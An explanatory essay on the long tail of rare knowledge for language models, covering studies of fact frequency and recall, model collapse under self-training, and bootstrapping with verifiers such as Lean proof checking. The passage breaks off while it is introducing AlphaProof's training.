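# Rare use cases with sparse data, and whether AI systems can bootstrap their own learning in them

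## What the long tail is and why more data reaches it slowly

The long tail is the many kinds of task, fact or event that are each rare but together make up a large share of all cases. In English, for example, "the", "of" and a few dozen other words make up much of any page, while most words in a dictionary would not turn up in a month of reading. Requests to AI systems follow a similar pattern. Huge numbers of people want an email rewritten or a common programming error explained, while very few want to know how a particular county court treats a late filing or how to restore the tension on a discontinued knitting machine. But there are a great many of these rare requests, and someone who relies on an AI system for a working week will probably make several.

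Large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have several kinds of long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes four: languages and dialects with little written material, cultures with a small presence online, specialist fields such as rare diseases and local law, and time, which includes events after a model's training and history that archives digitised late or incompletely. Some of these areas have little data only because nobody has paid to collect it. Others are sparse-data domains, in which few recorded examples exist however much one spends. For example, a disease with two hundred known patients cannot yield ten thousand case histories. This scarcity explains the interest in bootstrapping, in which a system improves by training on data or practice that it produced itself.

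### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model predicts each word in a huge body of text from the words before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) so that the model assigns the actual text a slightly higher probability.

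Later stages build on what the model learned in pretraining. One of them, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, the program compares the final answers with the known one, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts a manual or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model draws on them for as long as they stay there.

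Learners also differ in sample efficiency, which is how much they learn from each example. Current models learn little from each one. A good engineer can learn a new technique from one paper and some tinkering. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that models learned about the Transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and codebases. A learner that needs many examples of everything will do badly where few exist.

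### A calculation with a million kinds

A toy model illustrates how slowly extra data reaches the tail. Suppose people make a million kinds of request, and frequency falls as 1/rank, so the second most common kind comes up half as often as the first and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law, and web text roughly follows it. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the kind at rank *r* makes up 1/(14.4 *r*) of all requests. The top kind accounts for about 7% of requests, and the kind at rank 100,000 accounts for about one in 1.4 million.

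Suppose also that a model needs 100 mentions to learn a kind (an arbitrary round number) and that the training data has the same mix as the requests. A training set with *D* mentions in total then has *D*/(14.4 *r*) mentions of the kind at rank *r*, and the model learns every kind down to rank *D*/1,440. Ten times more data therefore covers ten times more kinds. But the top *r* kinds together make up about (ln *r* + 0.58)/14.4 of all use, so each tenfold increase in data adds only ln 10/14.4, or 16 percentage points, to the share of use the model covers.

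The last two columns below repeat the sum for heavier tails.

| Mentions in the training data | Kinds learned, of a million | Share of use covered | Share covered with a billion kinds | Share covered if frequency falls as 1/√rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 million | 1,000 | 52% | 33% | under 1% |
| 14.4 million | 10,000 | 68% | 44% | 7% |
| 144 million | 100,000 | 84% | 55% | 72% |
| 1.44 billion | 1,000,000 | 100% | 66% | 100% |

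In the basic case, the first 1.44 million mentions cover half of what people ask, and covering the last 16 percentage points takes about 1.3 billion more. A tail can be heavier in two ways. If there are a billion kinds instead of a million, each tenfold increase in mentions adds only 11 points. If there are still a million kinds but frequency falls more gently, as 1/√rank, hardly any kind is common enough to be covered with little data. Coverage then stays near zero for a long time before rising quickly, because even the rarest kind is not very rare. With both changes, 1.44 billion mentions cover less than 1% of use. Nobody knows which of these curves fits the real demand for AI, or even how to count the kinds.

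The toy model also treats every kind as separate, so it underestimates how much learning one skill helps with another. An AI system that has learned a hundred card games has a head start on the next one. This helps much less with isolated facts, because a system can't work out the year a bridge opened from what it knows about other bridges. The calculation therefore fits facts best, and these are also what researchers have measured most.

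### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of the long tail in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023). For each question in two standard trivia-style datasets, they estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document had to mention both Dante and Florence.

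The rule for identifying relevant documents is crude. For each of 300 questions, the researchers read a random document that the rule had counted as relevant. A third of these documents held enough to answer the question, another 27% held something useful, and roughly 40% held nothing useful. Even so, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

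Questions about obscure things do not seem to be inherently harder. When Kandpal and colleagues gave human raters the background text, the raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether the number of documents affects a model's accuracy, they trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions at each level of frequency (about 30% of the training set), and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many documents. It had little room to fall on questions that had only ever had a few, because the original model already did badly on them. The causal evidence is therefore strong for questions with many documents, but for those with few it mostly confirms that the model had learned very little from them.

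Moderately larger datasets, say five times the size, usually brought small gains. A different dataset wouldn't help much either. When the researchers ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in five separately collected bodies of text, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so what is rare in one scrape of the web tends to be rare in the others.

Larger models did help, but accuracy on rare questions rose by only a roughly constant amount each time model size was multiplied by the same factor. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted this trend extremely well (R² = 0.98), and extending it to human performance gave a model with over 10¹⁸ parameters. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as its example. Both figures are so far beyond the largest model in the data, which had 176 billion parameters, that they are better read as a sign that this route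 is hopeless than as estimates.

Retrieval worked much better. In a retrieval system, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can find the answer there. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose sharply, and rare questions became easier than common ones, as they were for people. With an ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs, the models were still more accurate than without retrieval at every level of frequency, and they no longer did badly on rare questions. The search program was slightly worse at finding passages on rare subjects.

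### Rare facts in the models of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the extrapolation looks too pessimistic, at least for the part of the tail that has a Wikipedia page. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts missing from the weights from facts that are stored but not recalled. To test storage, they gave the model the passage preceding the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question immediately. To test recall, they asked plain questions in two phrasings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there).

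The strongest models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and still had 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering added about 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Much of the knowledge that had seemed missing was stored in the model, but it could not recall it from the question alone.

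Two facts reconcile this with the line that needed a quintillion parameters. Kandpal and colleagues drew that line through a single family of models, so only size changed while the training data and method stayed fixed. Subjects with Wikipedia pages are also relatively prominent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure knowledge, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). The hardest tier includes computer scientists with ten to fifty citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name such a person's subfield and one real piece of their work. Li's explanation, which resembles the toy calculation, is that each model has a frequency cutoff that depends on its capacity, and that every multiplication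 of capacity moves the cutoff a step further down.

Li also tested whether models of a fixed size have become better at recalling rare facts over time. Small models have improved so much at reasoning that some researchers say capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If recall of rare facts had followed the same trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training methods can compress skills, but that a fact that can't be inferred from others, such as a founding year, takes up the same number of bits in any model. The work has a single author and the size estimates are coarse, but the gap between 1.3 and 0.13 is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with considerable error.

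For rare facts outside Wikipedia, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, took web pages that a standard quality filter for training data discards and looked for points on which sources disagree. For instance, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. They kept 1,094 such questions and tested 32 models on them without search access. The three strongest models gave at least one documented answer about 97–98% of the time, but gave both only about half the time. Small models often gave neither. In one model family, the rate of these failures fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. The low failure rates of the strongest models may partly reflect how the questions were selected, since Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources supported both answers, which favors facts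 that have been written up.

Models still have more room to improve on professional knowledge. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models again answer without search. In early September 2026 the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly. The test also scores models on an index from −100 to 100 that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The best score on this index rose from 4.8 in the paper that introduced the test to 33 by March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and 44 in September. Models have therefore improved quickly, both at answering the questions and at declining to answer when they don't know.

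### Why training favours frequent items

Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the model's prediction error averaged over all the training text, so each item counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In the toy model, the kind at rank 10 makes up one mention in 144, and the kind at rank 100,000 makes up one in 1.44 million. If learning either kind removes the same amount of error per mention, learning the common one lowers the loss ten thousand times as much. A model can therefore finish training with a very low loss and still have learned almost nothing about the rare kind.

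Items also influence the model's weights in proportion to how often they appear. Common items produce frequent, consistent updates, while rare items produce occasional small ones that later updates tend to overwrite. Badhe and colleagues call this gradient dilution. A generic guess is also often a better use of the model's capacity. When a text introduces an obscure person from eighteenth-century France, a model may do better on average by predicting "peasant" than by using capacity to learn who the person was.

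In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed the overwriting directly. They resumed training half-trained copies of OLMo, an open language model, after adding invented passages to the data, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. In the main runs, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time, it immediately assigned the invented facts a higher probability, but the gain then faded along a power law, quickly at first and more slowly later. Knowledge built up because the model saw the passage again before the previous gain had worn off. If the gaps are too long, nothing accumulates, which is how Chang and colleagues explain why models fail on the long tail. A model may never learn a fact that appears once in every few hundred billion words, however long it trains.

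In these experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter model. But copies that had already trained on far more text gained no more per encounter than earlier copies did. This suggests that more pretraining data helps by showing the model more things more often, not by making it learn faster from each one. The models were small by today's standards, so the exact spacing may not carry over to larger ones.

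How often a fact occurs in the training data is still a strong predictor of whether a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports this relation across languages and from the early stages of training. The relation is loose for any single fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), which follows individual facts through a training run, models picked up some facts that had occurred only one to ten times in a stretch of training and lost others that had occurred more than a thousand times.

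A model's design matters most where data is sparse. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models of four different designs on the same Wikipedia text. On facts with at least 1,024 mentions, the models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger ones had no clear advantage. On rarer facts, they scored between 26% and 33%, and the larger models and better designs did better. Tests of whether a new method improves sample efficiency should therefore include rare facts, where differences between models are easier to see.

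### Quantity, quality and coverage

Data can fall short in several ways, and the remedies differ. Forethought, crediting the researcher Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little material of a type the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the material demonstrates the right skills badly. A shortage of coverage means the skill or knowledge is missing from the data entirely, as when a collection of finished financial spreadsheets includes no record of how anyone built them.

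The tail is mainly a coverage problem. Each step of the toy calculation adds more data of the usual mix, which mostly repeats what the model has already learned. The near-identical rankings that Kandpal and colleagues found across five bodies of text suggest that even a separately collected dataset repeats the same emphasis. Improving quality can make coverage worse, because the filters that developers use to remove poor web pages also remove pages containing rare facts. This is why Pan and colleagues searched the discarded pages.

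A fair objection is that a fact appearing five times in the training data is present, and the model lacks only repetitions of it, which is a shortage of quantity. For such items, a developer can repeat or rephrase the few documents that exist, or find a method that learns from five mentions. But both approaches need a written record, and much skilled work leaves a product without any record of the steps, so even a better learner would have nothing to learn from. If models could learn from as few examples as people do, the thinly documented part of the tail would mostly go away, but the undocumented part would remain.

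### What can be looked up and what cannot

Retrieval handles a good part of the tail, and it already works for many of the obscure questions people ask. A model with a search tool can look up a county court's filing rules if the court has published them, so it does not need them in its weights. The results of Kandpal and colleagues suggest that rare facts are no harder than common ones when a model can use retrieval.

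Retrieval works less well for skills. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested language models trained on only 10 or 100 million words, closer to what a child hears than to the trillions in a commercial training set. A model had to prefer a sentence that used a rare word properly over one that misused it. Some pairs tested meaning (a boat does not sleep on a mat) and others tested grammar ("couldn't sleeping" is wrong). Accuracy fell steeply from common words to rare ones. Adding a simple retrieval-like step improved nearly all the models on meaning, but none of the gain carried over to grammar. These models were tiny, with around 150 million parameters, and a large one has no trouble with English grammar. Still, the split makes sense, because a reader can learn roughly what a word means from an example sentence but must already have the skill to use it correctly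 in a new one.

The same goes for larger skills. If a prompt includes the service manual for a knitting machine, a capable model will learn much of the job from it through in-context learning. But the prompt cannot include what a repairer knows from doing the job two hundred times if no one recorded it. People fill such gaps with practice, and bootstrapping is the attempt to let an AI system do the same.

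Bootstrapping usually runs as a self-improvement loop. First the model generates attempts, such as solutions, translations or movements of a robot arm. Then something scores them or selects among them. Finally, a training run updates the model on the attempts that did well, and the loop repeats with the improved model. The attempts are synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded from people or the world.

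The select step needs a verifier to decide whether an attempt is correct. The verifier may be a proof checker, a run of a program, a vote among the model's own answers, or a person. Verifiers differ in how much outside signal they provide, meaning information from beyond the model being trained. A proof checker provides a lot because it rejects a false proof even when the model rates it as plausible, whereas a vote among the model's own answers adds no information that wasn't already in the model.

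A training loop can raise a model's scores through amplification or expansion. Amplification makes the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally, such as a problem it used to solve once in fifty tries and now solves every time. Expansion lets the model solve problems it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts. Researchers tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training raises the score for a single attempt but not for several hundred attempts, it has only amplified the model's existing skills. This distinction matters for the long tail because amplification only works on skills that pretraining left at least a trace of. A loop with no outside signal can lose even those traces through model collapse, in which repeated training on model output reduces variety and accuracy, and rare items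 disappear first.

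## A language model retrained on its own text

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a language model writes a large batch of text, a new model is trained on it, and the new model writes the next batch. The loop has no verifier or outside signal. Few developers would try to teach a rare skill this way, but it is a useful baseline for judging loops that add either.

### Why rare items vanish first

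Consider the most favourable case, in which training works perfectly and the model writes an unlimited amount of text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out what happens. If *Q* is the distribution of text that the old model writes and *R* is that of its successor, the successor's average prediction error is

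H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*)

The first term, the entropy of *Q*, is the unpredictability of the text, which no successor can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *R* departs from *Q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *R* equals *Q*. An exact copy of *Q* therefore minimises the training objective, and nothing in that objective favours a better model.

Because real batches are finite, retraining can also erase rare facts. Suppose a model states a particular fact in one of every 10,000 sentences on average, and writes a batch of 10,000 sentences. Each sentence has a 0.9999 probability of omitting the fact, so the probability that the whole batch omits it is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If the batch does omit it, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in the batch, that model will never state the fact, so no later model can learn it either.

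The fact can also become more common in the next round by chance, since the batch has a 26% probability of containing it twice or more. But a later batch can still omit it, and then it can't come back. The table below shows what happens to items of different frequency over repeated rounds of 10,000 sentences.

| Share of the original text | Expected copies per batch | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 3 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
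|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |

This loss barely changes overall measures of variety. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ, and show that each round reduces it on average by 1/*N* of its value, where *N* is the batch size. With batches of 10,000 sentences, it falls by 0.1% over ten rounds, by which time the one-in-10,000 fact will probably have disappeared. Similarly, in the earlier toy model with a million kinds of request, one batch of 1.44 million mentions leaves out about 72% of the kinds, but those kinds make up only 13% of use.

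Larger batches help only by moving the threshold to rarer items. If the rounds continue forever with a fixed batch size, only one item eventually remains. The chance that a given item is the one left equals its original share, so the one-in-10,000 fact has a 99.99% chance of eventually disappearing.

Unlike a table of frequencies, a neural network assigns some probability to sentences it has never seen, so it can still produce one that follows from a pattern it knows, such as the plural of a rare noun. An arbitrary fact, such as a founding year, follows from no such pattern. However, most loops continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch, so a fact missing from one batch is still in the weights. It then fades as other text overwrites it, as Chang and colleagues observed with their invented passages.

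### The experiments that gave model collapse its name

The term "model collapse" comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. It attributes collapse mainly to finite samples. Collapse can be made worse if the model is too simple to represent the data or if training fails to find the best fit.

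Their language experiments used a collection of Wikipedia articles and OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured performance by perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next words. Training on the articles reduced the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset the same size as the original.

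When none of the original text was kept, performance got worse over the generations, although the models retained some of what they had learned from the real articles. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. The deterioration is more obvious in the sample outputs than in the averages. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition made performance worse, doubling the perplexity.

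Shumailov and colleagues also scored the generated text with the first model, which was trained on real articles. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. New errors were appearing as the original rare items disappeared. A model retrained on its own text can therefore produce plenty of unusual text without preserving any of the rare items in the real articles.

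The set-up probably exaggerated the speed of collapse, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so underrepresents rare ones from the start. Their theory shows that collapse is unavoidable only when each generation trains solely on the previous one's output, which few developers would do.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model trained only on the new collection; in the other, it trained on the original stories and all the collections generated since.

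With replacement, error on held-out original stories rose each round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell for every model size the researchers tried. The accumulating models also had more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the data grew equally fast but was entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly than with replacement, which suggests that keeping the original stories prevented the decline.

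They explain the result with linear regression, where one can calculate the error exactly. Each round fits a line to data that includes fresh noise, and the next round's data comes from the fitted line. With replacement, the noise from every round carries through in full, so the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. With accumulation, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then

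1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first-round error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

Accumulating data is closer to what developers do than replacing it. Human-written pages stay on the web when machine-written ones appear, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. In a sparse-data domain, someone with two hundred real case histories would also keep them after generating a thousand artificial ones. Neither experiment captures everything developers do, since they also filter synthetic text and collect new human text.

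Accumulation bounds the error, but in the regression model the error is still up to 64% higher than with the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data also did worse than one trained only on real data.

Researchers also disagree about how general the bound is. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays collapse.

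Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for average error that keeps growing, while Shumailov and colleagues use "early collapse" for the loss of the tails. Average error can stay within bounds while rare items disappear. Something like this happened when Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

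TinyStories was a poor test of whether rare facts survive, because it is written at a kindergarten reading level and has few of them to lose. Even its "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accumulation keeps each rare document in the training set, but after ten equal rounds the document's share of that set is a tenth of what it was. Unless the synthetic text repeats the document's content, the model trains on that content at longer intervals. If Chang and colleagues are right that facts fade between encounters, keeping a document may not be enough for the model to retain its content.

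### Three rounds with OLMo-2

These language models were all tiny, and some studies of larger models have reported that self-training improves them. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that the studies reporting improvement mostly used capable models, carefully designed prompts and filters, and tests on practical tasks, while those reporting collapse mostly used small models and plain generation, and measured perplexity. They therefore combined capable models with plain generation and measured both task performance and perplexity.

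The experiment used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose pretraining text is public. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

By the third round, performance had fallen in all six combinations of model and prompt. The smaller model's average over six standard tests dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original pretraining text also worsened in every case, although the larger model had improved on it after one round without a prompt. Scores on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, fell by 1.2 to 3.0 points.

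Filtering the generated text did not make the retrained model better than the starting model. For the smaller model's first round, the researchers generated three billion tokens, sorted the texts by the model's own perplexity and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third. The middle third did best but only matched the starting model's average of 59.9, and perplexity on the original text worsened with all three. Such a filter ranks texts by the probability the model already assigns them, so it adds no information about which ones are correct.

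To check that the training procedure wasn't at fault, Nakamura and colleagues also continued pretraining on a billion tokens of the curated text that OLMo-2 normally sees next. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6. The larger model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. GPT-4o then compared the synthetic and original texts as training material. For the smaller model without a prompt, it preferred the original in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

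The declines are small to be called collapse, and the results have no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The tests also don't separate rare facts from common ones. Still, the study is good evidence that plain self-training doesn't improve a capable model. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because of human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". That is plausible, but they did not test such a pipeline.

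### Adding correct answers to the loop

Zenil and colleagues compared a closed loop with loops that receive correct answers, though in a very artificial setting. They listed 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, such as repeating a pattern, and picked 48 as targets. For each target, a program received the first eight digits and had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed loop, the program added its own prediction to its evidence in each round. In a second loop, it received the true digit at a random position, and in a third, the true digit at the position where its prediction was least certain.

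The closed loop ended with 54% accuracy on later digits, barely better than guessing, while the second loop reached 99% and the third 100%. In all three loops, the rules the programs selected fitted their accumulated evidence perfectly, so a program checking only its own consistency could not have distinguished the failed loop from the successful ones.

This experiment uses no language model, and the right rule is always on the list. The result also follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 yes-or-no answers, and the first eight digits supply at most eight of them. That leaves five or six, close to the five rounds the best loop needed on average to find the rule. The experiment illustrates why outside answers matter, but it can't show how many a real AI system would need.

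Zenil and colleagues also calculate how quickly the share of real data can shrink in an idealised loop that mixes the true distribution with the model's own. The share can fall towards zero and the loop will still eventually remove all of the initial error, provided the share doesn't fall too fast. Real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of the error permanently.

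With finite samples, their proof also requires the number of real examples per round to grow without limit, which is impossible for a disease with two hundred known patients. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop might work with fewer real examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such loops, concludes that practical systems need not be completely closed, but nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

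### Whether processing can add information

A more general argument against bootstrapping rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the text a model trains on, and *Y* anything the model later writes. If *W* can affect *Y* only through *X*, then

I(*W*; *Y*) ≤ I(*W*; *X*)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For example, suppose the only surviving document about a village school says that it opened in the 1840s. If all ten years are equally likely, about 3.3 bits are missing. The model can write a thousand histories of the school and take a vote on the year, but the winning answer will be no better than a guess.

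The theorem is correct, but it applies only when nothing else connects *W* to *Y*. If someone uses the school's foundation stone to reject the wrong histories, the stone adds information even though the model wrote every word of the training data. The inequality also doesn't predict collapse, since a perfect copy would satisfy it.

A second limitation is that mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to extract information. The axioms of arithmetic determine every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds no information in this sense. But someone who knows only the axioms can't use a theorem until somebody has found its proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) centre their reply on this limitation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and argue that computation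 can increase it.

Cellular automata illustrate this. Each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule updates it from its own state and its two neighbours'. In one experiment, language models trained on 100 million tokens of examples had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces complex but partly regular patterns, they kept improving as training continued. All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced data with a lot for the models to learn.

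The reply refutes the claim that synthetic data can never teach a model anything. It doesn't show that any particular batch is worth training on, since the models learned nothing from rule 30, which took as much computation as rule 54. Finzi and colleagues also say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure helps with a given task. Everything the models learned was about an automaton whose rule and starting row were already fixed, and computation can't reveal a separate fact such as the year the school opened.

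### Missing information and missing computation

The two kinds of shortage need different remedies. A rough test for telling them apart is whether a very patient person, with only the text the model was trained on, could eventually work out the answer. If so, the model lacks only computation.

Many of the rare facts discussed earlier fail this test. The person could not work out an obscure engineer's date of birth, a local court's unwritten habits, or an undescribed symptom of a rare disease. Nor could they work out what happened last week. A closed loop can only produce guesses about such things, and training on the guesses makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. To learn the facts, someone has to find a document, ask a person or take a measurement.

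Other rare tasks pass the test. The full rules of an obscure card game determine which strategies are good, even if nobody has written about those strategies. A complete manual for a little-used programming language determines what a program written in it will do. Two parish registers may together establish that two people were cousins, even if neither register records it. The rare facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be stored in models but hard to recall also pass, because the models could often retrieve them by reasoning first.

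People can usually learn only part of a practical skill, such as repairing the knitting machine, by reasoning alone. The person in the room could work out why a stitch drops, but not how a forty-year-old spring behaves after a particular kind of wear.

Even where a model could improve through computation, without new facts about the world, it needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Formal mathematics suits bootstrapping so well because a proof checker reliably applies the rules of proof, even to proofs too long for the model to judge by itself. The checker adds no facts about the world, since the axioms and rules already determine its verdicts.

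## Formal mathematics: few human proofs, exact checking

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check each one against fixed axioms and rules. Few people write formal proofs, so human data is scarce, but the program is a nearly perfect verifier.

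### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. It represents a proof as an object that a computer can inspect. For example, the proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a small function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the part that does the final checking, confirms that the function returns a proof of Q and a proof of P, as the statement requires.

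People rarely write these functions directly. They enter tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify" that build the function in the background. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to prove. The kernel checks the finished function, so a false proof should not get through even if a tactic has a bug.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that finds proofs in Lean. Its training data give an idea of how scarce human-written Lean proofs are. The researchers pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. They took about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The tactics in those steps came to roughly 5 million tokens, about 1/60,000 of the pretraining data, though part of the pretraining data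 is code.

Formal proofs are scarce because they take so much work. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The proof in ordinary language filled 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

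### AlphaGeometry's home-made theorems

An earlier DeepMind system for geometry, AlphaGeometry, used no human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, and a deduction engine listed the facts that followed from each. The program then traced every fact back to the premises it depended on, which produced a theorem and its proof.

Some proofs used points that the theorem didn't mention. These were the most useful because they demonstrated the hard part of Olympiad geometry, knowing what extra point or line to draw. A language model trained on millions of these synthetic examples learned to suggest such additions, and the deduction engine derived the remaining steps. The method depends on an engine that can work out most of what follows from a diagram, and no comparable engine exists for number theory or algebra.

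### Eighty million problems from one million

AlphaProof's training resembles that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could start every chess game from the same position, but AlphaProof needed a huge supply of different problems to start from, all written in Lean, and people had written very few.

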